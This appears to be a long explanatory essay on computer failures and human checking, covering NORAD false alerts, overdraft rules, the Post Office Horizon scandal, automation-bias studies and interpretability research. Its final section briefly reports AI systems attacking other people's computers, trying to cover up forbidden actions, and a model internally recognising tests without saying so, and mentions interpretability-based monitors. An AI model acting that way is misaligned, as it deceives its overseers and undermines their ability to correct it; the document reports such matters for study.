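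The change took time to settle. According to a Department of Defense memo of 14 June, a message sent on 12 June clarified the interim procedures. But on 13 June, according to the National Security Archive, Brown was still telling Carter that any warning, false or not, would force SAC to take precautions.

This check was the cheapest repair, since it required no new equipment, and it covered the widest range of faults. But checking takes time, and in a real attack some sensors might not be working. That may be why the order to SAC had exceptions. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

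Comparing displays was also complicated. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at the other three command posts. The same sensor data could therefore produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

An officer who sees two displays disagree may not know whether one is broken or the programs merely differ. Identical software would remove that doubt, but a single programming mistake could then produce the same wrong answer at every command post, much as one error brought down AT&T's switches in 1990. The safest arrangement is probably to agree on what the displays should mean and keep the programs different.

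### One commander, and faster purchases

Hart and Goldwater thought the way the Air Force divided responsibility for missile warning revealed more of the trouble than the false alerts did. SAC managed the warning sensors, a second command managed the communications, a third ran the command post in Cheyenne Mountain and a fourth developed new equipment. The Air Force, encouraged by Congress, had been shrinking its air defences for a decade. Missile warning had lost staff and priority along with them, although it had become more important.

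The senators wanted one commander to manage all the equipment, and they wanted judging whether an attack was under way to stay a separate job from responding to it. They argued that both jobs would have to be done at a moment of extreme tension and called for different kinds of judgment. They admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question, though nobody they asked disagreed. Another argument for separation is that SAC's commander stood to lose his bombers if he dismissed a real warning, so he had a strong reason to act on a doubtful one.

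In 1982 the Air Force created a Space Command under the general who led NORAD, and the new command soon took over the warning sensors from the Strategic Air Command (SAC). This arrangement was close to what the senators had asked for.

Hart and Goldwater's third recommendation, to exempt missile warning from the rules for buying computers, caused a dispute. NORAD had to follow the same rules as an office buying computers for payroll records. They wrote that a typical improvement took five to seven years and that the equipment was usually obsolete before it went into use.

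Representative Jack Brooks, after whom the 1965 purchasing law was named, asked the GAO to investigate. Its auditors found no link between the law and either the false alerts or the delays. NORAD had taken a normal 34 months to award the contract for its new computers, but getting them fully working was then expected to take 121 months instead of the usual 30.

The GAO blamed the delay on divided management and on a 1970 decision requiring NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not built to handle data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 of its requirements, and programmers spent nearly $3 million a year adapting the standard software to a job it was unsuited to.

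This evidence shows that the law did not cause that particular delay, but it only partly answers the senators' criticism. They had never blamed purchasing for the June alerts, although Brooks's letter to the GAO implied that they had. According to NORAD figures that the GAO printed, a typical upgrade took 64 months, and more than half of that time passed before anyone signed a contract. When senior officials wanted the test facility urgently, they got approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

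The Joint Chiefs stopped requiring NORAD to use the standard computers in August 1981, but it was still using them four years later. After the House Committee on Government Operations published *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete* in 1982, the Pentagon said it would replace the machines by 1987. By 1985, the planned replacement had been delayed until 1992 at the earliest. The committee had also asked for progress reports every three months, which a Pentagon witness described as "a little much for us to do". Bowsher found no evidence that Congress had received any.

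GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) says in its summary that after almost eight years of work, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation. Two years later, GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated* estimated that modernisation would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress. The Air Force had also been putting off some requirements to stay within its short-term budget and schedule, which left more work for the end and raised the risk of further delay.

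A simpler weakness also took years to fix. When Cheyenne Mountain lost commercial electricity, its computers could be without power for five or six minutes until the backup came on, about as long as a president would have had to decide on a response. Auditors had reported the problem in the late 1970s, but the new power supply was not due for completion until November 1985.

### Did the false alerts stop?

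Bowsher told Congress in September 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped". According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off any alert measures.

NORAD's published counts are consistent with this. The number of missile display conferences about possible threats rose from 78 in 1979 to 255 in 1983. Most of these began with something the sensors had detected, so the rise does not show that the computers were getting worse. None of the conferences from 1981 to 1984 led to a threat assessment conference, compared with four in 1979 and 1980.

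The evidence suggests that the repairs did more to contain false warnings than to prevent them. That evidence is not strong, because four quiet years could be luck and the Pentagon was reluctant to publicise its troubles. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that they must pursue their fixes "with a minimum of publicity".

The table compares the main repairs by the faults they could have caught.

| Repair | Simulated attack, November 1979 | Failed chip, June 1980 | A fault nobody has foreseen |
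|---|---|---|---|
| Error-checking codes | No, because the false data would have arrived intact | Yes, if the check began before the chip | Only if it alters a message on the way |
| Display of outgoing messages | Little help, because NORAD's own screens already showed the attack | Yes | Only if it affects outgoing messages |
| New test message | No | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Separate test facility | Yes | No | Some, if testing brings them to light |
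| Sensor check before an alert | Yes | Yes | Most, unless the sensors are wrong too |

Engineers can design a precise repair only for a fault they have thought of, usually because it has just happened. Checking the sensors works against more faults because it relies on a second source of information instead of a prediction of what might break. It would have caught an error like the Soviet one of 1983, where the sensor itself gave a false reading, only if a different kind of sensor was available.

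### Limits and charges on overdrafts

The Federal Reserve had begun to worry about daylight overdrafts before the Bank of New York's software failed. Volcker (1985) reminded Congress that in May, six months before the failure, the Fed had announced measures to control them. From March 1986, the Fed capped each bank's overdraft at a multiple of its capital.

At first, the caps exempted overdrafts caused by deliveries of securities, which had been the entire problem in November 1985. They were exempt because a bank could not refuse securities, so a strict cap would have forced the Fed to block the deliveries itself.

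The Fed gradually tightened its rules on overdrafts. From 1988 it limited each securities transfer to $50 million, because dealers had been collecting large blocks of securities before sending them on, which left their clearing banks in debt for longer. In the early 1990s it began requiring collateral from banks that frequently ran large overdrafts from securities transfers. In April 1994 it began charging for overdrafts by the minute, and overdrafts fell by about 40%.

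That fall shows that banks could manage their ordinary overdrafts better once they had to pay for them. It doesn't show that a charge would make software more reliable. Under the policy in force since 2011, an overdraft with collateral behind it is free, and one without costs 0.5% a year. If the Bank of New York had owed $20 billion for five hours with no collateral, the charge would have been:

$20 billion × 0.005 × 5/24 ÷ 360 ≈ $58,000

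The bank did have collateral, so it might have paid nothing until the evening.

Charging for overdrafts, which was meant to limit risk, also led many banks to hold back payments until later in the day, when money had come in from others. A computer failure in the late afternoon could then trap more payments, with less time to recover. The Fed made secured overdrafts free partly to encourage banks to pay earlier.

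Volcker had favoured a penalty rate, and Ennis and Price note that since 2003 the Fed has charged one on discount window loans in general, whatever the reason for them. In March 2020 it removed most of that penalty because it wanted banks to borrow freely during the pandemic. A rate high enough to punish carelessness may also deter a sound bank that needs cash at once.

A less expensive measure was to embarrass banks that kept the securities wire open late. Before 1986, the New York Fed could extend the wire's hours without holding any particular bank responsible if at least two clearing banks had a backlog at closing time. GAO's *U.S. Government Securities* (1986) found that 19% of the extensions in 1985 were of this kind. From January 1986, a particular bank had to ask for each extension, except on days when everyone expected heavy trading, and the Fed named that bank to the whole market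 as the cause. In the first half of 1986, the wire closed about 45 minutes earlier on average than in 1985, although it carried more transfers.

The GAO had begun asking about the extensions in July 1985, so the change was not only a response to the Bank of New York. It gave brokers a public sign of which clearing banks were running late, which they had not had before.

### Capital, then recovery

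In 2004 the Basel Committee, in which the world's main bank regulators agree on common standards, added operational risk to its capital rules. Operational risk includes losses from failed computers, mistakes and fraud. Under the simplest method, a bank must have capital equal to 15% of its average annual gross income to cover such losses. A bank with $1 billion of income needs $150 million, however reliable its software is.

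Capital absorbs losses, but the Bank of New York paid only about $5 million in interest for its night in debt. It lacked cash and a working database. Ennis and Price doubt that regulation alone can work as well as pressure from customers who stand to lose money.

Newer rules focus on how quickly a firm can recover. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators told the most important clearing organisations to be able to resume work on the same day as a disruption, with a target of two hours. British banks must decide how long each important service can be down before it causes intolerable harm, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits. Under both approaches, firms plan on the assumption that something will fail, without having to predict what.

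The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, makes the directors of banks, insurers, exchanges and most other financial firms responsible for the risks from computers. The firms must test critical systems every year and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. They must also send a first report on any major failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

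Such a reporting deadline would have helped the New York Fed little in 1985. If the Bank of New York had classified its failure as major at 10 a.m., it could have reported it at 2 p.m. and still been on time. By 2:15, its overdraft had passed $20 billion. The reports are more useful afterwards, when regulators can compare failures across many firms.

The rules soon faced a large outage. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted thousands of businesses. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. Amazon later explained what had happened:

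1. Several copies of a program kept the internet addresses of one of its databases up to date, so that the loss of any one copy would not matter.
2. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, then ran unusually slowly.
3. Meanwhile, another copy installed a newer list.
4. The slow copy finally acted on its earlier check and replaced the newer list with its old one.
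5. The other copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no addresses at all.

Engineers had to step in by hand, and restoring everything took about 15 hours. The program had made the right check at the wrong time, so the error came in at a point the check did not cover, as with a parity bit. The extra copies, which Amazon ran for safety, also made the error possible.

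No bank could have found this fault by testing its own software. Britain and the EU both had powers to supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but neither had yet applied them to any supplier. The EU named its first 19, including Amazon, four weeks later. The banks recovered within the day. It is hard to say whether the new rules helped, because British banks do not have to publish the limits they set for themselves.

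### The profession makes a list

Computer scientists also responded to the failures. In October 1984 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for the field, passed a resolution on the risks of computers. The council called the infallibility of computers a myth and said the public had a right to expect proper steps to ensure reliability before anyone installed a system that could endanger people.

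The council wanted developers to answer four questions. What are the risks if the system fails? How reliable does it need to be, and is it that reliable? How was its reliability estimated and verified? Were the people who estimated and verified it independent of one another and of anyone with an interest in the system? These are good questions, and they apply to faults of any kind. But the ACM had no power over the Air Force or the banks and could not stop anyone from selling or installing a system without answers.

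The resolution's longest-lasting result was the RISKS Forum, which Peter Neumann opened on 1 August 1985, less than four months before the Bank of New York's failure. Readers emailed reports of computer failures, and Neumann edited them and published the arguments that followed. The forum was still appearing four decades later. A hospital engineer could read about a mistake at a bank or a missile base and recognise the same weakness at work, which an inquiry into a single accident would not have made easy.

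The collection is limited as evidence because it depends on volunteers and newspapers. Pilots and air traffic controllers had been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence since 1976, but the forum had no comparable arrangement with banks or armed forces, which could keep their failures secret. The collection also doesn't show how often people catch a computer's errors, since an operator who notices a wrong figure and corrects it rarely makes the news.

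## How often do people correct a computer that is wrong?

Lists of accidents leave out the errors that somebody caught, but experiments can count both the caught and the missed. In the best-known experiment, students followed a computer's wrong instructions about two times in three, although accurate instruments were on the same screen. Many safeguards, including the sensor check at SAC, rely on people doing better than that. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect.

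### The jobs that automation leaves

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of chemical plants and other automated processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who automate a job because they think people are unreliable still leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

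She gave several reasons to expect people to do this badly. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may overshoot and make the process swing back and forth. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong. And they need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency starts with almost no information.

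Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most basic objection was that a person can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because companies install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. She called this kind of checking "an impossible task", since the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

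She offered little data, but later studies support the point about skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

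NORAD's officers were a partial exception to Bainbridge's argument, because their daily warning conferences gave them practice at dismissing warnings. Bainbridge allowed for such exceptions, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If a fault could do unacceptable harm within seconds and no reliable automatic response existed, she thought nobody should build the plant.

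### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of these observations but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he blamed poor feedback.

In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the pull to one side until it could correct no further, and the crew then had no time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. They regained control, but the aircraft was badly damaged. Norman imagined the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have been just as far removed from the flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

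He also described a 1979 crash that automation did not cause, in which a commuter aircraft came in too low over Cape Cod. The first officer called out warnings, but the captain, who was incapacitated and may have been dead, did not answer. The captain rarely answered anyway, so the silence seemed normal. In an earlier United Airlines study, captains in a simulator pretended to be incapacitated during a landing, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground.

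Norman thought that automation in the 1980s was advanced enough to take over a task but not to report on how the task was going, and that designers should make it either simpler or more intelligent. He disagreed with Bainbridge, who expected each improvement in the machine to make the operator's remaining work harder.

One of Norman's own cases is evidence against his argument. During a fuel leak in another aircraft, the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, but none of the crew noticed until the flight engineer spotted an odd fuel reading. When researchers informally replayed the incident in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. Norman concluded that people need information in a form they will pay attention to, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it without irritating them.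 Knight Capital also received feedback, in 97 emails that went unread.

### Eighty students and an unreliable assistant

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what is apparently the same experiment.

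Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

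| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

A student who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88, so human supervision added less than one correct response in 100. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not simply trust it too much. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

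Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. They are a good reason to doubt that a person will catch the machine's errors. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, so the results are a poor reason to remove it.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation didn't help students catch events that the aid failed to announce, probably because it is easier to check an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

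Professional pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who were playing for course credit and might have been careless. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared, so pilots' reports of having checked are weak evidence that they did.

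### When is it sensible to obey?

Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misdescribe their causes and lead to the wrong remedy. Following a good machine is often reasonable. Suppose that a computer and a person each choose between two answers, that the computer is right 95% of the time and the person 85%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases:

- The computer is right and the person wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 × 1,000 ≈ 142 cases.
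- The person is right and the computer wrong in 0.85 × 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 43 cases.

When a person and the computer disagree, the computer is right about 77% of the time, so always overruling it would do harm. If the person can consult an instrument that is right 99% of the time, the computer is right in about 10 disagreements for every 50 in which the person is right, and the person should overrule it. The students had such an instrument and did not use it enough. A person with only a hunch has a much weaker case for overruling the computer.

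### Doctors, chatbots and confident advice

Experiments with AI advice have found the same pattern among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

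*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included checking its output.

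Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles on which the obvious answer is wrong, with a chatbot they could consult. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the researchers had set it to answer correctly and lowered accuracy by 15 points when they had set it to answer incorrectly. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers helped people resist bad advice but did not remove its effect.

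Other researchers have found that people favor computer advice only slightly, or give it too little weight. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The experiments don't show whether people followed both too readily. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people check facts online with an AI's help. On average, people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. No single error rate applies to all these settings, and telling people to trust computers less would have made the fact-checkers less accurate.

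The most practical finding is that what a computer shows with its answer affects whether people accept its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a chatbot. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers, since they had something to check the answer against. Norman had hoped for machines that would talk to their users as a colleague does, but fluent talk can also make an error more convincing.

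### One minute to identify a Tornado

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computers track each object, classify it by its flight path and other signs, and either recommend targets or, in automatic mode, fire at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the battery crew's screen, its symbol appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, got no reply, and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

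The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it could not easily get a wider picture of the air traffic. Its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

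NORAD's officers had seen that their sensors detected nothing, and took this as evidence that no attack was under way. The Patriot crew, however, thought the Tornado was more likely to be hostile because it sent no identifying signal, and they might have been killed if they had waited.

On 2 April another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest account of the incident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that they could not fire by themselves. An officer now ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and did not understand that this was in effect an order to fire because the battery was still in automatic mode. It fired two missiles, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

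The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a low rate of misclassification was bound to endanger friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. More control alone would have left them with the job that Bainbridge thought impossible.

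### The Post Office and its accounts

In the British Post Office scandal, the subpostmasters who used the computer system often noticed that it was wrong, but the Post Office refused to believe them.

Postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually told the postmaster to pay the shortfall.

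Software faults could make accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch that she also ran. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The smaller branch had received £8,000, but its accounts showed £32,000, so it appeared to have lost £24,000. Fujitsu later found 112 cases of this fault, going back five years.

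In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. It found that senior Post Office staff knew this too, or should have known it, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system.

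The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and did so on Horizon's evidence from 2000 to 2013. Other authorities prosecuted in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people. Another 50 to 60 are known to have been prosecuted but not convicted. Many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. Lawyers would have told them that admitting false accounting would probably keep them out of prison, which gave innocent people a strong reason to plead guilty. The Post Office also suspended thousands of postmasters and pursued some into bankruptcy.

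The law made a defence harder. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 2000, after the Law Commission concluded that it "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The commission's argument was reasonable, since proving that every routine machine works is expensive and most errors are obvious. But Horizon's errors looked like theft, and the records that might have exposed them belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, so defendants had to challenge the Post Office to get the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption.

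In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants against the Post Office, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament passed an act in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

The inquiry heard of 13 people, six of them former postmasters, whose families say they took their own lives because of false shortfalls. Williams wrote that he could not definitively find that Horizon had caused all 13 deaths, but he did not rule it out "as a real possibility". At least 59 other people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. If the families are right, faulty bookkeeping software contributed to more deaths than the two Patriot errors did, and it could do so only because people in authority repeatedly believed its figures over the word of those who used it.

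Compensation has been slow. Williams found that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been "unnecessarily adversarial" in their first offers on large claims, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025). By the end of July 2026, payments had reached about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). In the largest scheme, 12,260 of 14,609 claims had been settled. In June, a committee of MPs had urged ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. In October, Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* (2026) that the total had passed £1.7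 billion, that wrongly prosecuted postmasters had until the following summer to apply, and that there would be an investigation into software the Post Office had used before Horizon.

Reform of the presumption has been even slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on whether and how to change it. The consultation closed that April, and the ministry still listed no outcome after Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026. Any new rule has to distinguish complex systems such as Horizon from the phones and cameras that supply evidence in many ordinary trials. Restoring the old rule might not be enough, since under it the Post Office would presumably have produced a witness to say that Horizon was working.

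### When checking works

People are most likely to correct a computer when they have independent evidence, time to consult it, authority to disagree, and no penalty for disagreeing. The table shows how these conditions apply to five cases.

| Who had to check | Independent evidence | Time | Authority to disagree | Penalty for disagreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD's officers, 1980 | Strong: silent sensors | Minutes | Yes | None known | Rejected the warning |
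| Petrov, 1983 | Weak | Minutes | To report, not to decide | Possible | Rejected the warning |
| Students with the aid | Strong: accurate gauges | About 10 seconds | Yes | None | Followed most wrong instructions |
| Tornado's Patriot crew, 2003 | Almost none | About a minute | Yes | Death, if the missile was real | Fired |
| Postmasters | Their own cash and records, but not Fujitsu's | Weeks or more | No | Debt, dismissal or prosecution | Often noticed, but could not correct it |

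Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that people will correct a computer. The students met all of them except perhaps time and still obeyed, while Petrov met few of them and was right. The Bank of New York's staff knew that their system had failed, but even with full authority to disagree with it, they would not have known where to send the securities.

Even a little extra work can make people less likely to correct a computer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it, apparently because agreeing was less work. An employer who wants errors reported should therefore make reporting one as easy as approving the output.

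Larger penalties can come from outside the workplace. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A hospital can tell its radiologists to overrule the computer whenever they think it is wrong, but they will know that a mistake puts them at greater legal risk if the computer did not make it too.

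## Do computers that learn from data change the problem?

A model that has learned from data may contain no faulty part to find. In June 1980, by contrast, NORAD's engineers traced a wrong number on a screen to one device, and then to one chip. At Knight Capital, investigators could name the old function, the forgotten server and the year programmers moved the counter. A learned model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and researchers can so far explain only some of what those numbers do. Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that institutions made decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and his complaint fits these models better than the patched programs he had in mind.

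### Written rules and fitted numbers

Suppose a warning program receives one signal from a satellite and one from a radar, each 1 if the sensor has detected something and 0 if it hasn't. A programmer writes a rule that raises the alarm only if both signals are 1. If the program later raises an alarm on the satellite's signal alone, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it.

In a learned version, the programmer writes only a general formula:

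score = *a* × satellite + *b* × radar

The alarm sounds if the score is above 0.5. Nobody chooses *a* and *b*. The computer starts with arbitrary values, tries the formula on past examples, measures the error and adjusts both numbers slightly to reduce it, over and over again. If the examples are test launches that both sensors detected and quiet nights when neither detected anything, training could produce either of these models:

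| Numbers after training | Test launch (1 and 1) | Quiet night (0 and 0) | Sunlit cloud (1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 | 1.0, alarm | 0, no alarm | 0.9, alarm |
| *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.6 | 1.0, alarm | 0, no alarm | 0.4, no alarm |

Both models get every past example right. Only the first raises the alarm over a cloud like the one that probably caused the Soviet alert of 1983, and only because of the values it happened to start with. In every example, either both sensors gave a signal or neither did, so the examples could not show which sensor the model should rely on.

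Anyone can spot the flaw in a model with two numbers, but Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion. It is a language model from China, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. Reading its numbers at one a second would take more than 7,400 years, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

In Wiener's example of the checkers program, the programmer chose which features of the game the computer weighed, but large modern models learn their own features during training. Training examples also take the place of a detailed specification. McCarthy was right that wrong assumptions produce wrong answers, but in a learned model the wrong assumption may be one that nobody wrote down.

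Repairs to a learned model are also less certain. Engineers can retrain it with sunlit clouds among the examples, but this changes many of its numbers and may alter how it handles other inputs. However, they can test a learned model on millions of cases, which they could not do with a duty officer.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. In late 2025, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page where the AI company Anthropic publishes this research, stated of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The company's researchers had hoped to break models into components that people could understand, and then describe how the components work together.

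On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had changed its priorities and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. New models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people could learn less from reading what the models did write. Investigators also needed to explain real incidents, including some in which AI systems had attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

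The team has had more success in turning a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described one method:

1. The researchers record the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at some point while handling a piece of text.
2. A second model turns the list into a description in ordinary English.
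3. A third model receives only the description and tries to recreate the original list.
4. Training rewards the second and third models when the recreated list is close to the original, which is possible only if the description carried enough information.

Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. The researchers needed to confirm these findings by other means, and did, because the training rewards descriptions that help to recreate the activations, whether or not the descriptions are true. The second and third models also begin as copies of the model under study, so they may share its blind spots and do not provide the independent confirmation that warning officers call dual phenomenology.

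Lindsey says tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

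Researchers at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, think the field has given up on full explanation too soon. A neuron in such a model is a small unit that combines its inputs by a formula similar to the one for the two sensors. For years, most researchers believed that each neuron did several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. In the last layer of an image model once thought hopeless to interpret, almost no neurons made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of them did. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons would be active.

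In a sympathetic reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) highlighted the finding that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The blogger added that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the results hold for the laboratories' unpublished designs. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron does is only a start. NORAD's engineers knew what every part of the multiplexer was for, and the accidents Perrow studied came from parts that were each well understood but interacted in unexpected ways.

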